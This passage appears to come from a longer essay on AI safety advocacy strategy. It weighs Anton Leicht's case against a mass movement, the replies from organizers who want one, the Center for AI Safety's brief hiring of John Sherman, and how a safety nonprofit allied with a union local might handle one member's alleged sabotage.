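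Given the Green Party's lost votes and the FBI's interest in Greenpeace, one reader was too optimistic in arguing that ecoterrorists were clearly distinct from mainstream climate activists and had done them little harm. The reader thought any violence over AI would probably come from a separate faction too, but voters and federal agents may miss a distinction that is obvious to people who follow a movement closely.

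But the research doesn't support the essay's prediction either. More than half of the Barcelona respondents still supported 15M after several nights of rioting linked to the movement. The effects in German news coverage were short-lived. American concern about disorder lasted for years and declined rapidly only after 1971, but it followed repeated riots in many cities. The attack on Sam Altman's home was a single violent act, and less than four weeks later the AFL-CIO and its partners added the Future of Life Institute to their letter to Congress. The response might have been different if the attack had killed someone.

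The essay is more convincing about institutions than about public opinion. A payment company can drop a small nonprofit after one alarming headline because it loses almost nothing by being cautious. None of these experiments measured such decisions. The FBI's investigations of peaceful environmentalists show that officials can suspect many people besides those who set the fires. But those investigations came during years of arson, and Greenpeace survived them.

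## Whether safety advocates should build a mass movement

Moderate groups have little influence over radicals they have never met, but they can choose their own members and allies. AI safety advocates disagree about how broad their coalition should be. Some want a mass movement that includes workers, parents and opponents of data centers. Others think such a movement would soon lose its focus on extinction risk, and that safety groups would be held responsible for the actions of people they don't know.

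### Three options once jobs dominate

Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer who is now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, expected this choice to become urgent once AI began to replace workers. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, from February 2025, he predicted that jobs would crowd out other AI issues, because voters notice layoffs and politicians are used to promising to prevent them. He had just watched executives announce a $500 billion investment in computing power and promise great scientific advances, while reporters kept asking about unemployment.

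He saw three options. One was for advocates to ally with "incumbents", the workers and organizations with most to lose from AI, as they had when they sought SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047. That would bring them voters if a backlash came, but it would make it much harder to present safety rules as pro-technology to officials such as David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser.

Safety advocates could instead ally with the technology's backers. Many advocates also believe that AI could make the world far better, and differ from the backers mainly over how easily it could go wrong. The backers were also in power, but angry voters could eventually vote them out, and the next government could reject the safety agenda along with them.

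If advocates stayed out, they would offer technical proposals to both parties without joining either. Leicht doubted that any politician would then accept the sacrifices that a measure like a slowdown requires. If a few organizations took sides anyway, they could also make the whole field look partisan.

He did not recommend any of the three. The second has since lost much of its appeal, because a White House adviser blamed "doomers" for the attack on Altman's home and the administration has tried to block state laws that safety groups support. The case for staying out is stronger. Jordan Schneider, interviewing Leicht in August 2026 for ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, pointed out that an administration publicly committed to doing nothing about AI had intervened dramatically once the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model frightened officials. They seem to have acted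 without pressure from a mass movement. But Leicht thought the resulting policy suited hacking and little else. Giving defenders early access to a model helps them repair software, but it would do little good if the model could design new pathogens.

### Leicht's case against a popular movement

In September 2025 Leicht went further and told safety advocates not to build a popular movement. PauseAI was growing, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction risk, were about to publish a book for the general public. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* first argues that a movement's demands are hard to change. People join for a simple demand and tend to see any change to it as betrayal, but useful AI policy has to change with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would already have been stuck with an unworkable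 demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Leaders of an AI safety movement would struggle to convince supporters that a new demand was better than the old one, since a fall in extinction risk can't be counted in the same way.

Causes with more supporters and clearer demands might also capture the movement. Most people who want AI regulated are not thinking about loss of control, so organizers would have to recruit them through jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies. Leicht expected these causes to turn the movement into an "everything bagel" of populist commitments, which legislators could satisfy without doing anything about catastrophic risk.

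Leicht also worried about the appearance of astroturfing, or paid support made to look spontaneous. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted to strike a proposed ban on state AI laws. In his account, populists such as Steve Bannon won that fight because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If safety donors had spent the previous year organizing those populists, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the campaign as bought.

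His last objection was that the public would judge the field by a movement's worst members, since few people know anything else about the field. He accepted that radicals can help moderates when people see a clear difference between them, but he thought shared donors would make that difference very hard to see.

Leicht proposed narrow groups instead, each speaking for particular people on their own issue. His model was Encode, a youth organization that made progress by campaigning on sexual abuse images of children. Other groups could speak for workers or artists. If one of them behaved badly, critics would have less reason to blame a safety institute. So he objects to safety donors creating one big movement and expecting to steer it, not to working with labor.

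Some of Leicht's argument has held up well. Garry Tan's complaint in April about an ideology "backed by billions" was close to the astroturfing charge Leicht had predicted, and PauseAI had to answer for a man whose only involvement was on its public chat server. Leicht's point about demands is less convincing, because PauseAI has asked for much the same halt since 2023 without splitting over new versions of it. He would probably reply that a demand can be stable and still be useless. He also overlooks that an alliance with existing unions is a partial defense against the charge of astroturfing, since nobody can plausibly claim that safety donors created the AFL-CIO's membership.

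### The price of a broad alliance in Congress

In *The Flood*, Leicht returned to the subject in July 2026 with an example from Congress. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had drafted the Great American AI Act, a bill of nearly 300 pages. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the government's center for AI standards. In exchange, it would have blocked many state laws on AI development.

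Prominent safety groups rejected the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that barely mentioned the bill's safety provisions and linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings. Leicht thought the groups had allied themselves with unions, child-safety campaigners and populists, most of whom would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk. He warned that safety advocates could come to act like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

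He conceded that the bill would probably have failed anyway, and that waiting for a better one was a reasonable bet. The groups may also have opposed it for their own reasons, since California and New York had already passed laws they liked. But Americans for Responsible Innovation had signed labor's letter to Congress that spring demanding that federal law leave states free to go further. Supporting Trahan's bill a few weeks later would have meant breaking with the other signers.

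Leicht wanted many more safety organizations, with different donors and politics, so that some could have supported the bill while others fought it. He acknowledged the objection that Democrats are the party most likely to regulate technology and can't win a majority if labor opposes them. Safety advocates who offend unions may therefore stay independent but fail to get any legislation passed.

### The replies from people who want a movement

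*The AI safety movement needs normies*, published by Transformer soon after the attack on Altman's home, collected the replies to Leicht. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First called Leicht's view "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" common in AI safety. He argued that Congress will pass something on AI, and that the groups that have organized will decide what it contains. Safety advocates can't match the industry's money, he said, so they need allies with power of their own. He regards lost jobs and surveillance as "symptoms" of a deeper problem, unaccountable billionaires, which he thinks safety advocates have been trying to address all along.

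John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to ordinary people, cares most about extinction but told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." He wants advocates to talk to parents, office workers and people who live near data centers about whatever already worries them. Akshyae Singh, co-founder of a program for video creators who cover AI safety, thinks people in the field hesitate because they want "absolute concrete proof" that something will work before they try it.

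The best evidence for their side is a 2025 poll by Seismic, in which existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Advocates who campaign on extinction alone are therefore choosing the concern the public ranks lowest. But the poll also supports Leicht's fear of capture. Union members would presumably rank extinction last too, so their leaders would have little reason to defend a safety clause if asked to trade it away.

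In March 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban new data centers until Congress passed broad AI legislation. Sanders talked about extinction at length. Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes, electricity costs and immigration enforcement, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. The article called safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, but concluded that populism might be the only way to get any attention for extinction, because a strong law written by experts seemed even less likely.

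The two camps have also been uncomfortable working together. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a February protest in Britain that PauseAI organized with the left-leaning group Pull the Plug. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, thought afterward that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and that he had supported general hostility toward big technology companies. The technology writer Brian Merchant said Sanders's remarks on extinction were "alienating among certain people on the labor left." Many of those people think the companies exaggerate what AI can do, whereas safety advocates worry because they think AI is so capable.

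Safety advocates' own protests have grown but remain small. About 200 people joined the Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March, compared with about 25 at earlier American protests. The march's organizer, Michaël Trazzi, told Understanding AI that he wanted a demand AI companies' own employees could support, rather than the largest possible protest. The demand was that each company pause if every other company did too. This approach is closer to persuading insiders than to McCoy's mass politics.

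Workers and safety advocates want to halt different things, and the difference could matter most in a crisis. If unemployment reached 10%, Leicht told ChinaTalk, voters would demand that companies stop deploying AI, and companies could comply while still building stronger models for internal use. Some of the scenarios that most worry safety advocates begin with models like these. Stopping deployment alone might even increase the risk of extinction, since outsiders would know less about the models.

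### If the movement is coming anyway

Some writers think Leicht's advice is too late. The founder of a group called Sapiens First argues in *A Political Movement Will Save Us from Extinction* that the populist movement "is happening regardless" and that safety advocates should try to use it. *Artificial Debates*, a blog post by a writer from Hungary, predicts that an opportunistic political force will organize the anger professionally and demand a ban on AI, because radical slogans spread further than moderate ones. The post cites a British survey in which the two groups of voters most hostile to AI made up 45% of the population. The writer thinks these voters are already persuaded and need only a "vehicle".

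If that is right, safety advocates can't prevent a chaotic movement by declining to start one. Advocates who joined late would have little say over a movement that somebody else had built, and would probably still share the blame for what its members did.

Building a mass movement might also put safety advocates on one side of party politics. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* warns that opponents will use the moratorium to portray all AI regulation, including later proposals to control computing power, as left-wing environmentalism. A reader of the Transformer article similarly objected that a purely left-wing movement could not influence a right-wing administration, and suggested appealing to populist conservatives in their own terms. The Pro-Human AI Declaration was an attempt to avoid this problem, and both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed it, but getting their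 followers to protest together would be harder.

### Organizing as a peaceful outlet

The point most relevant to militancy came from Valerie Sizemore, who argued after the April attack that organizing gives people an alternative to violence. Mauro Lubrano similarly told Goldman that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns, and he advised engaging with groups that oppose AI instead of dismissing them as technophobes. In Tech Policy Press, Jordyn Abrams recommends strengthening democracy as a remedy for anti-technology violence.

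But if violence follows when lawful remedies fail, a lawful outlet for anger has to produce results. A worker who marches every month for a global halt, and sees the companies release a stronger model each time, may conclude that marching is useless. Local campaigns are more likely to succeed. Opponents of data centers stopped more than 25 projects in 2025, according to figures from the news site Heatmap that Understanding AI cites, and about 40% of the projects that met local opposition were canceled. Bargaining over AI at a single workplace can also produce results that members notice. If safety advocates want organizing to reduce violence, they probably need some demands modest enough to win, and unions would want the same from them.

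### John Sherman and the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety tried to reach a mass audience in May 2025, when it hired John Sherman as its national spokesperson. Sherman was a former journalist who had won a Peabody Award, and his podcast on extinction had more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers. In *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, the center promised video advertisements, new podcasts, local organizing and work with influencers, all meant to make AI risk "a kitchen-table conversation".

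A little over two weeks later, the center parted with him over clips in which he spoke of burning down the labs. It had hired the podcaster for the way he spoke to the public. He had made the remarks to podcast listeners, and the center could probably have found them before it made him its national voice. Its own announcement had quoted him describing extinction as "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered." The center evidently accepted violent descriptions of what AI might do to people, but not talk of violence against AI companies. That is a sensible rule, though critics such as Nirit Weiss-Blatt would answer that violent descriptions of extinction can radicalize people too.

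The center lost its spokesperson and presumably much of the campaign it had planned around him, and it annoyed some of its supporters. Dirk, in *Dirk's quick takes*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argued that giving in to the pressure made the critics look right. Another commenter thought the center should not have hired him if it was going to "fire him for that". In November 2025, someone who disagreed replied that a public speaker addresses everyone listening, including people who are unwell and inclined to violence. Within days, OpenAI had locked down its offices over Sam Kirchner's alleged threats. Nobody has shown that Kirchner heard Sherman's remark, but the timing made the warning harder to dismiss as only a public relations concern.

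The damage seems to have been limited. By spring 2026 the Center for AI Safety was advertising for several staff, including a head of public engagement, and Sherman was running his own nonprofit. One commenter on Dirk's post had suggested roughly this arrangement, in which people who say such things work outside organizations that need allies to pass laws. It resembles Leicht's proposal for separate groups. It would protect the center only if the public noticed the separation, and most people would not have noticed any if someone had attacked a lab during Sherman's two weeks at the center.

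### If police arrested a member of an allied union local

Suppose a safety nonprofit with six employees has worked for a year with a union local of call-center staff. Both support a state bill requiring outside testing of the most capable models and advance notice before a company replaces workers with AI. Two weeks before the vote, somebody damages equipment at an AI company's building, but nobody is hurt. Police arrest a shop steward from the local, who denies doing it. The local's president says the company's security staff singled out the steward as a troublemaker.

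If the nonprofit stays in the alliance, its donors will want an explanation that day. Opponents will circulate a photograph of its director beside the steward at a rally. Some legislators who liked the testing clause will drop the bill, particularly those who were only half interested. The local will also want the nonprofit to say the steward is innocent, and will probably resent a refusal.

If the nonprofit leaves, the photograph will still exist, and critics may treat the departure as an admission, as Dirk thought they would in Sherman's case. The bill may lose the union's support or its testing clause. Other unions will learn that safety groups abandon an ally over an accusation. Some of the local's members may decide that the nonprofit was on the companies' side all along, which could make it a target as well as a scapegoat.

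If the nonprofit had never joined the alliance, there would be no photograph and no calls from donors. Leicht's warnings look strongest here. But a commentator could still blame "doomers", as several did in April when no alliance was involved. The nonprofit would also have spent the year without the local's members, and legislators might have written a bill about layoffs with no testing clause. These losses would occur whether or not anyone committed sabotage, and newspapers would not report them.

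Some of the consequences would depend on what a court found months later.

| The nonprofit's choice | If a court convicts the steward | If the charges collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and vouch for him | Loses the public's trust, as Samuel Gompers did in 1911 | Earns the local's lasting loyalty |
| Stay and take no position on his guilt | Suffers from the association, but has misled nobody | Faces some resentment, but probably keeps the alliance |
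| Leave | Looks prudent to donors, and unreliable to some unions | Has deserted an innocent man's union |
| Never join | Has little to explain | Has little to explain |

If the local's officers planned or paid for the sabotage, as the ironworkers' leaders did before 1910, the nonprofit should leave at once. But if the steward acted alone, the local would be no more responsible for him than PauseAI was for a man on its chat server. In April, safety groups asked the public to distinguish between an organization and one person connected to it, so they could hardly refuse to do the same for a union.

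The scenario doesn't fully support either McCoy or Leicht. A mass movement of the kind McCoy describes would include hundreds of such locals, and its leaders would know very little about most of them. If safety advocates took Leicht's caution as a reason to avoid unions altogether, they would be safer from this particular scandal but have less influence in every legislature. Working with one local on one bill seems better than either approach, as long as the nonprofit decides beforehand what it will do if something goes wrong.

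### Safeguards and their limits

An alliance limited to a single bill makes each partner less responsible for the other's positions. A safety nonprofit can say that it agreed with the union about testing and layoff notices, and the alliance ends with the vote. However, a union local whose members campaigned for a testing bill may expect the nonprofit's support in its next fight, which might be over data centers. Arnet (2026), in *Should Blue-Collar Workers Care About AI Taking White-Collar Jobs?*, describes Democratic politicians caught between unions that want data centers and voters who don't, and a safety group could end up in the same position.

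Partners can also agree on nonviolence in advance, but they have to define it. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by a safety advocate, argues for counting attacks on property as violence, though probably not graffiti. Arson can kill people, confrontations over property can escalate, and a movement that the public sees as violent can't change that view by defining violence more narrowly. Stop AI also counts attacks on property as violence. PauseAI avoids the question by forbidding anything illegal. Unions would find that rule hard to accept, because governments sometimes outlaw ordinary labor tactics. The Los Angeles metalworkers who kept picketing in 1910, for example, would have broken it.

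Even a clear agreement binds mainly the people who sign it. Stop AI's members liked to cite research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan on why peaceful campaigns succeed more often than violent ones, but Kirchner allegedly renounced nonviolence anyway. An agreement still makes it easier to expel someone quickly, because nobody has to argue about whether he broke a rule.

Prompt condemnation takes little effort, and the experiments on climate groups suggest it can help moderates. PauseAI's statement in April expressed disapproval and gave reporters its account of the suspect, but several commentators still blamed the movement. Holly Elmore expects such blame to become harder to assign as people learn more about AI, and told Goldman that the public would see it is "not so easy" to treat all the groups alike. That may take years. In a coalition, condemnation can also offend an ally whose member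 is under arrest, so the partners would do well to agree on the wording in advance.

Warning likely targets, as Stop AI did when Kirchner disappeared, may prevent more injuries than any statement. But Stop AI could do this only because people close to him had noticed a change, and a large movement will have many members whom nobody knows well. A warning can also be wrong, and armed police might then confront an innocent person.

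A warning can also hurt the group that gives it. Techdirt reproduced Stop AI's own account of Kirchner's behavior in an article that blamed "doomer rhetoric" for radicalizing him. If Stop AI had kept quiet, its critics would have had less to quote, but the companies would have had less chance to protect their staff.

The problem would be worse in a union, because many members would see a call to an employer's security department as informing on a colleague. They would have some reason for this view, since AI companies now keep lists of people who worry them. A coalition could agree that anyone who fears an attack should call the police first, and that the police or a lawyer should contact the company. That would be slower than calling the company directly, so the agreement would need an exception for immediate danger.
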